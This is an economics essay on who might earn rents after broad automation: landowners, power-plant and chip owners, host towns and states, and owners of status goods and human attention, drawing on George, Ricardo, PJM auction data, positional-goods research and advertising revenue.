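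Low wages would not necessarily mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. In the earlier article, Barnett also mentions government welfare and charity, but warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. George and Barnett therefore agree about wages but differ on whether people without land would have some other claim on the output.

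### What land has earned so far

The Black Death reduced the number of workers but not the amount of land. If a third of workers die in the example above, wages rise by 13% and total rent falls by 25%. George describes the same pattern in fourteenth-century England in *The Persistence of Poverty Amid Advancing Wealth*, another chapter of *Progress and Poverty*. He writes that rents fell and wages rose so much that landholders turned to the law to hold wages down.

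George was much worse at predicting the century after the book. He claimed in the chapter that greater productive power had raised the value of land everywhere without raising the value of labour anywhere. Wages in the industrial countries then rose enormously, while land did surprisingly badly. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles house prices for 14 advanced economies back to 1870. After inflation, average prices hardly rose until the middle of the twentieth century. Residential land held its value until the First World War, lost much of it between the wars, and only regained its pre-1913 level in the 1970s. Railways and cars probably explain part of this, since they brought a lot of cheap land within reach of city jobs.

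Farmland fell behind the rest of the economy for longer. Knoll and colleagues find that its average real price in 11 countries has a little more than doubled since 1900, a rise of less than 1% a year. Income per person in most of the countries they studied grew by around 2% a year, which makes it about nine times higher over the same period. This fits Ricardo's manure example well. Farming now accounts for only about 1% of American output, so rent on farmland can't be a large part of national income.

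Housing land has done far better since the Second World War. Between 1950 and 2012, real house prices rose by a factor of 3.3, construction costs by 1.5 and the estimated price of residential land by 7.5. Knoll and colleagues attribute 84% of the rise in house prices to land, assuming that land makes up half of a home's value. The figure is 76% if land's share is a quarter and 92% if it is three-quarters. However, starting in 1950 makes land's gains look larger because its price was unusually low then, and since 1980 the price has roughly doubled.

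House price growth also varied widely between countries. Real prices rose by about 2% a year over the long run in Australia and Canada but by only 0.4% in Germany. In Japan, where land made up 77% of the value of housing in 2010, prices fell significantly over the two decades to 2012.

Land prices can mislead because they also depend on interest rates. A plot that earns 1,000 a year is worth 20,000 to an investor who wants a 5% return and 50,000 to one who accepts 2%, with no change in rent. Rognlie (2015) avoids this problem in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* by measuring net income, which is income minus depreciation (the cost of replacing what wears out). In the seven largest advanced economies, net income from housing rose from about 3% of private-sector income in 1948 to 9% in 2010, while net income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%. Housing accounts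 for the whole long-run increase in capital's share of income.

Rognlie's explanation is that land became scarcer and housebuilding more expensive, while people were reluctant to make do with less housing. Higher rents per home therefore more than offset the smaller quantity of housing. Hubmer's results did not show this kind of shift towards a scarce good. Depreciation may explain part of the difference. Firms have to spend much of what they earn from computers and software on replacing them, so equipment can account for a growing share of gross income while its owners keep little of the gain.

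Rognlie's figures are the best evidence that a scarce good can take a rising share of income in a modern economy. But they include income from buildings as well as land, and much of that income is rent that the national accounts treat homeowners as paying to themselves. Planning rules have also restricted building in many cities, so legislators could reverse some of the scarcity. The figures stop in 2010, and the recent fall in the American labour share has come with record profits, which suggests that landowners are not the main winners this time.

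### Which land would gain

A large part of the value of city land comes from access to work. Suppose a central flat saves its occupant 90 minutes of travel a day over one at the edge of the city. That is 360 hours over 240 working days. If the occupant values that time at their wage of 20 an hour, they would pay up to 7,200 a year more in rent. An investor who wants a 4% return would pay 180,000 for that extra rent. If automation cut the wage to 2.50 an hour, the time saved would be worth 900 a year. If the occupant stopped working, they would no longer pay extra for a shorter commute.

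In the 2026 interview, Patel doubted that ordinary homeowners would do well. Patel argued that a typical American's main asset is a house, that its value comes from being close to other people, and that this closeness won't matter much to production once machines do the work. Trammell added that rich people won't bid up the price of ordinary houses either. Imas thought a land tax would therefore raise too little to pay for large social programmes.

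That argument is persuasive for a plain house in a commuter suburb, but people also live in cities to be near other people. Friends, restaurants and concerts would still be there, and so would some of the jobs if Imas is right about the demand for human-made goods. Access to city jobs probably doesn't explain the whole boom in house prices either, because Knoll and colleagues found that rural prices had also risen strongly since the 1970s in the five countries they checked, though less than urban ones.

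Rich buyers are more likely to raise the price of the best places. In *Progress and Poverty*, George described a man who had grown rich and owned a town house that filled a whole block, two or three country houses and a private racetrack. George estimated that he needed at least a thousand times as much land as when he was poor. If automation made many more people that rich, the price of beaches, lakesides and famous streets could rise even while suburban prices fell. Total land value could then go up while most homeowners lost money.

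Farmland and empty land might become more valuable as sites for factories, solar panels and computers, which need space but not good schools nearby. If the law allows owners to convert any plot to such uses, its price can't stay below what buyers would pay to use it that way. But one square kilometre of desert is much like another, so competition between owners would keep rents low until most of the suitable sites were in use. A site with a good connection to the power grid is harder to replace.

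Ricardo did not count payments for coal or stone as rent, because the buyer takes the material away and leaves the owner with less. Automation could bring poor deposits into use by making mining cheaper. If demand for metal grew enough, owners of rich deposits would earn more from the difference in quality, as in the example of the three grades of land. If cheap extraction or recycling met the demand, the poor deposits would stay in the ground and the rich ones would lose part of their advantage.

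### What landowners could withhold

Landowners as a class would easily pass the first of the four tests of leverage, because all people and machines need space. Individual owners are in a weaker position, because someone who needs a warehouse site can usually go to another owner. But a developer who needs one particular plot to finish a railway may have to pay its owner a great deal, unless the government can force a sale.

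Whether landowners can withhold land together depends on how concentrated ownership is. George put the land of England at £4.5 billion and described it as belonging to a few thousand people, a group small enough to act together. Modern homeownership is much more widely spread, which is good for the distribution of income but makes it hard for owners to threaten to withhold land together. Homeowners also can't count on gaining leverage by withholding the land they live on, because the buyer may not want suburban plots. Land is unusually easy to tax or seize, because owners can't hide it or move it abroad.

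The bargaining power of people who own no land depends partly on whether they can use some for free. George compared two kinds of mining in the American West. In the Californian gold rush, anyone could dig on unclaimed ground. This gave even people who never mined a better alternative to their jobs, and restaurants in San Francisco had to pay cooks $500 a month to keep them. At the Comstock Lode, a richer deposit, owners quickly monopolised the ground, and the wealth raised the price of the mines. Miners there earned four dollars a day, which George credited to their strong union.

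If machines elsewhere could produce the same things for almost nothing, free land would be less useful to someone who could work it only by hand, though it would still give them somewhere to live and grow food. Once robot owners are bidding for the same land, a tenant has to match what they would pay, and do so again each time the lease runs out. Homeowners don't have to match those bids to stay in their homes, even if the market value of their house falls, as long as they can pay the property tax. Zoning laws that reserve land for housing could protect tenants too, but only while people who need housing have enough influence to keep those laws in place.

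## Do energy and computing power stay scarce?

Unlike land, power plants and chips earn mostly what Marshall called quasi-rent, extra income that lasts only until supply catches up. That makes them a less reliable source of income to live on. At an interest rate of 5%, a plot that earns 100 a year forever is worth 2,000, while an extra 100 a year for only five years is worth 433.

### Why new power plants are slow to arrive

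Data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects about 950 for 2030, which would be only around 3% of world demand. The strain is much greater in the United States, where data centres accounted for around half of the increase in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. S&P Global (2025) forecast that the power American data centres need from the grid would rise from 61.8 gigawatts in 2025 to 134.4 in 2030.

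The effect on prices is easiest to see at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its customers pay for electricity, but they also pay power plants to be available in a given year. An auction sets the price of this availability, and old and new plants receive the same amount. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total payments |
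|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion |

A price cap held down the last three results. PJM estimates that the latest price would have been about $555 without it. Even with the cap, a plant credited with 1,000 megawatts will earn about $119 million for 2028/29, up from $10.6 million for 2024/25, though its owner may have added no capacity.

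So far the high price has brought in very little new supply. New and upgraded plants provided 525 megawatts in the latest auction, or 0.4% of the total. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites an estimate that large new users, mainly data centres, raised payments in the 2026/27 auction by 82% but the amount of capacity by 0.7%.

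A data centre can be running in two or three years, but new gas projects in PJM's area have waited an average of 7.4 years just to complete the studies required for a grid connection. Permits can take years too, and gas turbines are in short supply: Lahvis and colleagues cite worldwide orders of 110 gigawatts in 2025, when manufacturers could make only 60 to 70. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously because earlier booms left them with too many factories. These problems remain even after a project is approved to connect to the grid. PJM (2025) counted more than 46 gigawatts of approved projects that developers had not yet built.

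S&P Global's *Navigating US Data Center Energy Demand* forecasts that the shortage will be worst through 2028 and 2029, when supply begins to catch up. Developers have proposed 811 projects to add supply, totalling about 220 gigawatts, in the first round of PJM's reformed connection process. But PJM also expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036. Each shortage may be temporary, but owners could still do well for a decade or more if demand keeps outpacing supply.

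Demand could also fall short of forecasts. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), PJM's independent market monitor found that forecasts of unbuilt data centres had raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones had raised them by only 4%. Much of today's rent therefore depends on data centres that may never open. An analyst quoted in Energy Risk's *US power markets grapple with surging AI demand* points out that AI data centres can't use more power than the available chips draw, and expects grid operators to cut their forecasts.

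### Who received the money

Most of this money goes to existing plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in availability payments through 2033 would support new supply. But the IEA found no general uplift in energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, though the fortunes of turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear firms had become more closely tied to AI.

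Other electricity customers have paid much of the bill. PJM's market monitor estimates that data centres caused $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in PJM's last four main auctions, according to Utility Dive. Partly because of these charges, average bills in New Jersey rose by about 17–20% in 2025. Households that owned shares in power plants would have got some of the money back.

Plant owners also control something that people need and can't easily replace, but regulators decide how far they can exploit it. PJM's latest auction failed a test of whether the market could do without three of its suppliers, so a few owners acting together could have forced up the price. But the rules require most existing plants to offer their capacity, and PJM limited the price they could ask.

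### Are old AI chips becoming more valuable?

Chips normally lose value quickly because better ones replace them. In the interview with Patel, Trammell described the value of computation as halving every 18 months. Patel said AI may have broken this pattern, because an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

The price data mostly don't support that claim. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history in which the average rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices started lower, at $2.65–3.30, and fell to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. They recovered to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026, still lower than in 2023.

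Rents then rose further. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, puts the price at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to old ones. That is close to the top of the 2023 contract range, so the claim can look true depending on which two prices someone compares. By mid-October, however, one index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

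There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that chips are holding their value unusually well. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) finds that the median advertised rent for 2020–2023 chips rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026. For the newest group it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though the mix of chips on offer changed. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips, a 2020 design, under contracts that run into 2029. The article gives power constraints as one reason, so the electricity shortage may be supporting the price of old chips.

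### When computing power earns a lasting rent

Even if nobody could make another chip, chip owners might not keep earning rent. Song compares two ways computing power could be limited.

In the first, the number of chips is fixed but better technology lets each one do more. Suppose output is A × √(K × Z), where A is the level of technology, K is a fixed stock of 100 chips and Z is the amount of other inputs, such as energy. Buyers want exactly 100 units of output. With A = 1, producing them takes 100 units of other inputs, and under competition chip owners earn a rent worth the same amount. If A rises to 10, the same output takes only 1 unit of other inputs, and the rent falls from 100 to 1 even though the number of chips hasn't changed.

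In Song's second case, output has a hard limit, and buyers want more than that limit allows. Suppose a network can complete only 100 tasks a day. Buyers will pay 8 for the last task and each task costs 3 to run, so the owners collect a rent of (8 − 3) × 100 = 500. If the running cost falls to zero, buyers will still pay 8, and the rent rises to 800. Better technology benefits the owners in this case because it lowers their costs without removing the limit. In Song's simulations, rent falls from 64 to almost nothing in the first case and rises from 446 to 607 in the second.

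The first result depends heavily on the assumption that demand is fixed. In that example, chip owners always receive half of what buyers spend on the output, so their rent would grow if cheaper computing raised total spending on it. Something like that may be happening. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, so existing chips should be able to do far more. But users have moved to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

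The present market looks more like Song's second case, since SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a long-term contract as sold out from February to April 2026. The limit need not be permanent, because manufacturers can build more factories, though the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last at least through 2027. Someone who buys chips for lifelong income is betting that demand will exceed supply for decades, and will also have to replace the chips as they wear out.

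### How far energy supply could grow

Energy becomes scarce in the strict sense only when people can't produce more of it at any reasonable price, and by rough arithmetic the world is far from that point. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power on average. A solar farm yields around 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so covering a tenth of all land would supply about 150 terawatts, or seven and a half times present use.

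Nuclear and fusion plants would need much less land than solar farms, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat from present energy use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. If these plants supplied a hundred times as much energy, they would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the same heating effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar farms add less heat because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

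How soon these limits matter depends almost entirely on growth:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until solar farms would need a tenth of all land | Years until waste heat matches a doubling of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102 | 233 |
| 10% | 21 | 48 |
| 30% | 8 | 18 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |

At ordinary growth rates, then, nobody alive today will see energy become permanently scarce. Broad automation could bring the date much closer, because machines that build power plants and other machines might expand the energy supply far faster than people have. The IEA expects far less growth, with AI-driven economic growth raising world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035. Moving computers and their solar panels into orbit would avoid both limits, at least for computing.

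If the economy reached the limits, sunny land would earn the kind of rent Ricardo described. Waste heat warms everyone's climate, whoever owns the power plant, so governments would probably have to ration the right to release it. The income from that right would go to whoever received the permits.

### What towns and states can get for their consent

Builders also need permission, and residents can refuse it even if nobody needs their labour. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the same site under county rules, with a design that needed far less water for cooling. That autumn, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for another project, and the developer and landowners sued. The township settled, letting the project proceed in return for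 about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. That was a small sum compared with the value of the development, which was in the billions.

The bargaining model from earlier helps explain why a town may get so little. Suppose a data centre is worth 1,000 to its builder at one site and 950 at the next best, and that noise and traffic would cost the town 20. Agreement creates a surplus of 1,000 − 950 − 20 = 30. If they split it equally, the builder pays the town 35, which covers the damage and leaves a gain of 15. If all the possible host towns negotiated together and the builder had no other options, the surplus would be 980 and the payment 510. If a second site were just as good as the first, even a builder who urgently needed a site would have no reason to pay much more than the damage.

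Refusals can still have an effect if there are enough of them. Utility Dive cites a mid-2026 report by the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS, which said opposition was growing across the United States, some major projects had been cancelled, and states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's market monitor, says the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules and wants data centres to buy their power in a separate auction.

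States have obtained more than towns, partly because they can act through regulators. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the federal energy regulator that PJM's prices were unjust, and won the price cap in a settlement that also gave plant owners a minimum price. The monitor estimated that the arrangement saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. PJM has since extended the arrangement but warns that a cap can reduce investment. Developers have less reason to build if they expect politicians to step in whenever prices rise, which could make the shortage last longer.

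In January 2026 all 13 governors in PJM's area and a federal council set out shared principles. They want new power plants to get guaranteed revenue for up to 15 years, with the cost falling on the electricity suppliers of data centres that neither bring their own power nor accept interruptions. Acting together makes it harder for developers to play one state off against another, but developers can still build outside the region, for example in Texas, where the grid operator has projected up to 78 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2031. Other developers are building their own gas plants, although the IEA calculates that a reliable supply would take 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. The cost of these alternatives sets a rough ceiling on what PJM's states can charge for access to their grid.

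## Who gains from the scarcity of status and attention?

A contest has only one first place, however much electricity or computing power is available. The economist Fred Hirsch built *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) around this fact to explain why growth kept disappointing rich societies that kept pursuing it. In what Hirsch called the material economy, better methods keep raising output, so most people can eventually have what only the rich have now, but in the positional economy, the supply of a good can't grow much without spoiling it.

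### Why growth raises the price of rank

Hirsch never defined a positional good precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the idea from his examples, which include Old Master paintings, which no one can make more of; status symbols, which stop conferring status once everyone owns one; and undiscovered beaches, which may be just as beautiful after the crowds arrive but no longer offer what drew people there. Hirsch's term therefore covered almost anything in fixed supply, while most economists now follow Robert Frank and reserve it for goods that people judge by comparison.

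The two meanings have caused some confusion. The Cato Institute's *Robert Frank's Strange Case for Taxing the Rich* objects that Frank counts houses and cars as positional although their supply isn't fixed, and leisure as non-positional although courtside basketball seats are strictly limited. Frank's classification makes sense if the scarce thing is rank, because only one house on a street can be the largest, however many large houses builders add.

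Suppose two families want the best house in town. One earns 100 a year and the other 80, and each would pay up to a quarter of its income to live there. The richer family gets the house by paying just over 20, because the other family can't go above 20. If both incomes rise tenfold, the same family gets the same house and pays just over 200. There is still only one best house, and its owner collects the whole increase in what the family pays.

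Rivals can also use up resources without paying any owner. Hirsch's example was leadership jobs. Applicants spend more and more years in education to get them, although the number of jobs barely changes. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of his book, compares the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does.

*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) compares competition for status to a military arms race. For example, two neighbouring families might each start with 100. An extension costs 20 and adds nothing to their comfort, but having the larger house is worth 30 to a family, and having the smaller one is as bad as losing 30. If neither builds, each keeps 100. If only one builds, it ends up with 100 − 20 + 30 = 110 and the other with 70. If both build, neither house is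 larger and each family has 80. Each family is better off building whatever the other does (110 rather than 100, or 80 rather than 70), so both build and end up 20 worse off than if neither had.

Today much of that 20 goes to builders. After broad automation, most of it would go to the owners of the machines and materials, so even intense competition for status could create little work for people.

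Frank argues that such races spread down the income scale, as each group's houses change what the group just below considers acceptable. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that Frank says traditional theories predict from the median earner's income. That is suggestive, but the typical buyer of a new house may be richer than the typical earner. Frank also points out that families can join the race without envy, because parents who fall behind in spending on housing may have to send their children to a below-average school.

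### How much people care about rank

According to Frank, most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they choose the longer holiday even when others get more, preferring four weeks when others get six to two weeks when others get one.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway had put similar choices to 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). One choice was between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

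Later surveys found a similar ordering of goods, but people often cared less about rank. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month when others get €2,000 and €4,000 when others get €6,000. Only 32.8% took the lower income, though it meant giving up a quarter of their money, compared with half in the Harvard survey. For leisure, 25.3% chose relative over absolute advantage, and for debt, 16.4% did. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose relative advantage. The German survey let people say they had no preference, which may explain some of the difference from the Harvard results. A Swedish survey quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* also found that people cared about rank in income and cars but much less in leisure and car safety.

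People answering hypothetical questions may not want to admit to vanity. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, a study of 4,934 Americans. Each choice listed a person's own income, the average income in the country and what others believed the person earned. Some participants predicted what most others would choose instead of stating their own preference, and earned a bonus if they were right. Their answers imply that a typical person would give up 0.164% of their income to make the average income 1% lower, and 0.259% to look 1% richer. For someone on $50,000, that is about $82 and $130.

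Bottan and colleagues estimate that privately knowing one is richer matters at most 19.3% as much as having others believe it. To keep embarrassment from affecting the answers, they asked people to predict what others would want. When they asked people directly about their own wishes, people on average said they preferred to look poorer. The estimate therefore depends on the indirect method, which works only if people project their own wishes onto others.

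Surveys of wellbeing mostly support this. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, which covers 109 nations, finds that income rank predicts positive and negative feelings and expected life satisfaction, while absolute income adds nothing significant once rank is included. But on its own, income explains only 2.3% of the variation in expected life satisfaction, and rank only 3.2%. *Standing in Others' Shoes* reports that other people's higher incomes are associated with lower wellbeing in rich countries, but that the relationship disappears or reverses in poorer and transition economies. This may be because people there take a neighbour's success as a sign that they might soon do well too.

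Many people care about rank, though far from all do. There are enough of them to keep prices high for the best addresses, because a few determined bidders can drive up the price in an auction.

### How sellers can create exclusivity

A seller can make an object scarce on purpose. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when someone who wants it more than they do can't have it. In their model, the value of owning something is the owner's own taste for it plus a fraction of how much the keenest excluded person's taste exceeds the owner's. If your taste for a print is 4, the keenest excluded person's is 7 and the fraction is a half, owning the print is worth 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 to you. If the excluded person's taste is only 3, it is worth 4.

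Their first experiment offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four, six or eight. In some groups, the experimenter rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to buy. People were not competing for the shirts, so excluding someone did not improve anyone else's chance of getting one. The median amount people would pay was $2.50 without exclusion and $5 with it.

The second experiment, with 274 people, auctioned a single shirt in each group. When the experimenter randomly barred two of the six people in a group, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than six bidders did when everyone could take part, even though less competition should lower the price. The effect mostly disappeared when people knew that those barred were the ones who wanted the shirt least. A third experiment, with 446 people online and an art print, also found that offers depended on whether other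 people wanted the item and could not have it. Among buyers who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, 51% offered more as the number who might be barred rose, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less.

In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if 40 of them, chosen at random, could not. The median rose from $4 to $6. A seller whose costs were at least $2 per print would have made more profit with 60 potential customers than with 100.

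The purchases were small, and nobody knows whether people would spend a large part of their budgets on the same pleasure. The online buyers were also anonymous, which suggests that their satisfaction was private, and Bottan and colleagues' estimates imply that such satisfaction is small. Still, the experiments show that whoever controls the number of buyers could profit by making a print scarce, even though it costs almost nothing to copy. The income goes to the owner of the brand, club or platform, who may be neither an artist nor a worker.

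### Lawyers, weapons and advertising

Much more than admiration can be at stake in a contest. The loser of a lawsuit pays damages, and the loser of a war may cease to exist. Weapons and legal services are therefore contest goods, and Trammell's essay for Forethought adds hacking, cybersecurity, marketing and political persuasion to the list. Machines could make all of these much cheaper without reducing what people spend on them.

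A standard model of contests shows why. Two sides fight over a prize worth 100. If they buy a and b hours of legal work, the first side's chance of winning is

aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ),

where r measures how strongly the amount of work decides the case. Each side keeps buying until another unit of spending raises its expected winnings by no more than it costs. When the sides are equal, each spends r × 100/4:

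| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's hours | Each side's spending | Hours each buys at a price of 1 | Hours each buys at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 50 | 500 |

When legal work becomes ten times cheaper, both sides in a lawsuit buy ten times as much, pay the same bill and still have an even chance of winning. Trammell treats this as a natural central case, in which a contest good keeps a steady share of spending as its quantity grows.

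Abundance may also change how decisive spending is (r). Once both sides in a lawsuit have found every relevant document and argument, Trammell suggests, more legal work may be almost useless because the facts will decide the case. If r fell from 1 to 0.5, total spending would fall from 50 to 25. In war, spending might become more decisive. Small armies sometimes win through luck or surprise, but with very large forces these could matter so little that the biggest spender would nearly always win. If r rose from 1 to 2, the rivals would together spend 100, the full value of the prize.

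In Trammell's extreme case, where the largest force always wins, additional weapons stay just as valuable as everyone acquires more, and the military's share of spending can keep rising indefinitely. Spending in the example is capped at 100 because the prize is worth only 100, but a state that fears conquest may regard everything it has as the prize.

Such an arms race would benefit the suppliers of whatever limited the number of weapons, such as chips, energy, metals and factories. Spending on contests leaves less money to pay people for their work. Contests also weaken the idea that the rich will eventually have enough machine-made goods, because nobody can have enough weapons while an enemy is still buying more.

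### Competing through investment

Trammell expects that the rich in an automated economy will at first spend some of their money on human-made goods and services, such as a large household staff or a private concert. Human time is limited and conspicuous, so buying it would show wealth in a way that buying another robot could not. This could help workers, but the money could just as well go to the owners of other scarce things.

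The rich can also win status by owning productive things. Trammell's examples include sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels, whose owners often accept a lower return for the prestige. Trammell thinks a similar motive partly explains why Elon Musk bought Twitter and founded SpaceX, and why Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin. In its purest form, this rivalry is a competition for a higher place on the list of the world's richest people.

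The effect of rivalry among the rich on everyone else depends on what the rivals spend their money on. Suppose two billionaires each spend 100 a year to outdo the other. If they hire musicians, the 200 goes to wages. If they buy beach houses, the money goes to the existing owners. If they compete to own the most machines, and machines build those machines, almost none of the money pays for human work, and each billionaire has more to compete with the next year. Trammell argues that wealth would gradually shift towards people who prefer competing over machines, and that two such people could in principle be enough to drive capital's share of income to 100%.

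This argument assumes that the rivals respect one another for wealth itself. What earns status does change, and a very rich society might admire patrons of musicians more than owners of server farms. But that admiration would have to be strong enough to keep redirecting money away from the fastest-growing fortunes.

### What an hour of attention earns

Nearly everyone owns some attention. Someone who sleeps eight hours has 16 waking hours a day, however rich they are, and eight billion people have about 130 billion between them. Machines can vastly increase the number of films, messages and advertisements competing for those hours.

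Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as multiplying rabbits use up lettuce. In his words, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) identifies this as Simon's main contribution, because it moved the discussion from the supply of information to the scarce attention that information consumes.

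Company accounts give a rough idea of what this scarcity is worth. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $60.80 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and an average of 3.60 billion daily users in June. That works out to about 19 cents per user per day. The report doesn't include how long people spend on Meta's apps, but an hour of attention earns Meta about 37 cents if the average is half an hour a day, 19 cents if it is one hour, and 9 cents if it is two.

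Users receive messages, videos and contact with friends, but usually no money. Meta's costs were about 13 cents per user per day, including some investment in future products, and its operating profit was just under 6 cents. If Meta gave all of that profit to its users, each would get about $21 a year. Even all of its revenue would come to only $68 each. Advertisers pay much more to reach people in rich countries, so an American's share would be well above average, but still too small to live on.

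The price of attention seems to be rising. Meta's revenue grew 28% in a year while its daily users grew 3%, so revenue per user rose by about 24%. Its price per ad rose 12% and the number of ads shown rose 14%. The previous quarter's increases were 12% and 19%, according to Meta (2026). This fits Simon's argument, but Meta collects the extra money. Each person's attention is scarce to them, while Meta can combine the attention of billions of people and sell access to it.

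Income from advertising can add to people's other income but can't replace all of it, because advertisers pay to reach people who can buy things. If people lost their wages and had no other income, an hour of their attention would be just as scarce but worth very little to a hotel or a car company.

### When software reads and buys for people

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, could weaken the market for human attention even while people still have money. Simon argued that a computer saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent meets this condition when it reads 200 hotel pages and makes one booking, but it worsens the shortage of attention when it sends its owner 20 reports to read.

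Suppose a hotel earns 30 from each booking, and one in every hundred people who see its advertisement books a room. The hotel will pay up to 0.30 to show the advertisement to one more person. If AI agents choose the hotel, advertising to people becomes worthless. The hotel might cut its price instead, letting travellers keep up to 30 per booking. The company that runs the agent might take much of the 30 as a commission. Or hotels might spend the money competing to influence the agents instead of competing for human attention. Trammell's list of contest goods includes this kind of marketing.

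The result depends on whom the agent serves and how easily people can switch to another, since easy switching gives them a good outside option. A traveller whose agent holds ten years of messages, preferences and passwords may put up with worse recommendations than one who can switch in a minute.

People would still decide for themselves what to watch, whom to meet and whether to go to a concert, since software can't enjoy a concert for them. Checking what AI agents do might also require their attention. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on growth. In their model, more computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking it can't fall as far because checking depends on human time and experience. Income then moves to whoever can verify results, prove where they came from or insure customers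 against mistakes.

Checking AI systems' work would be a much better use of scarce attention than watching advertisements, but Catalini and colleagues explain why this role may not last. Experts learn by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. Current experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. Firms also have an incentive to skip checking when they keep the gains from fast deployment and others bear much of the risk.

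Suppose a careful check costs a firm 50 and prevents an expected loss of 200, but only 30 of that loss would fall on the firm. The firm saves 20 by not checking, while society as a whole loses 150. The human checker is valuable to society but has no leverage over the firm. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would give the checker leverage, at least until machines could check reliably. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking other AI systems may miss the same errors and create false confidence. But their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how long people will remain better at spotting such errors.

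### Refusing to look and refusing to admire

Attention does well on the last of the four tests of leverage. A company can distract people, and a government can force them to sit through a speech, but neither can use a person's attention without that person. Attention does worse on the other three tests. Sellers and politicians need people's attention mainly because those people have money or votes, one viewer is usually a good substitute for another, and the users of a large platform hardly ever withhold their attention together.

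If one user left Meta for a year, the company would lose about $68 of revenue on average. If a tenth of its users stayed away for a day, it would lose about $67 million, a tenth of that day's revenue. A boycott would have to be large and long to put pressure on Meta, and each person who joined would lose touch with friends who stayed. A users' union could in theory solve this problem, but it would need members in many countries who cared enough to give up something they liked for a small payment.

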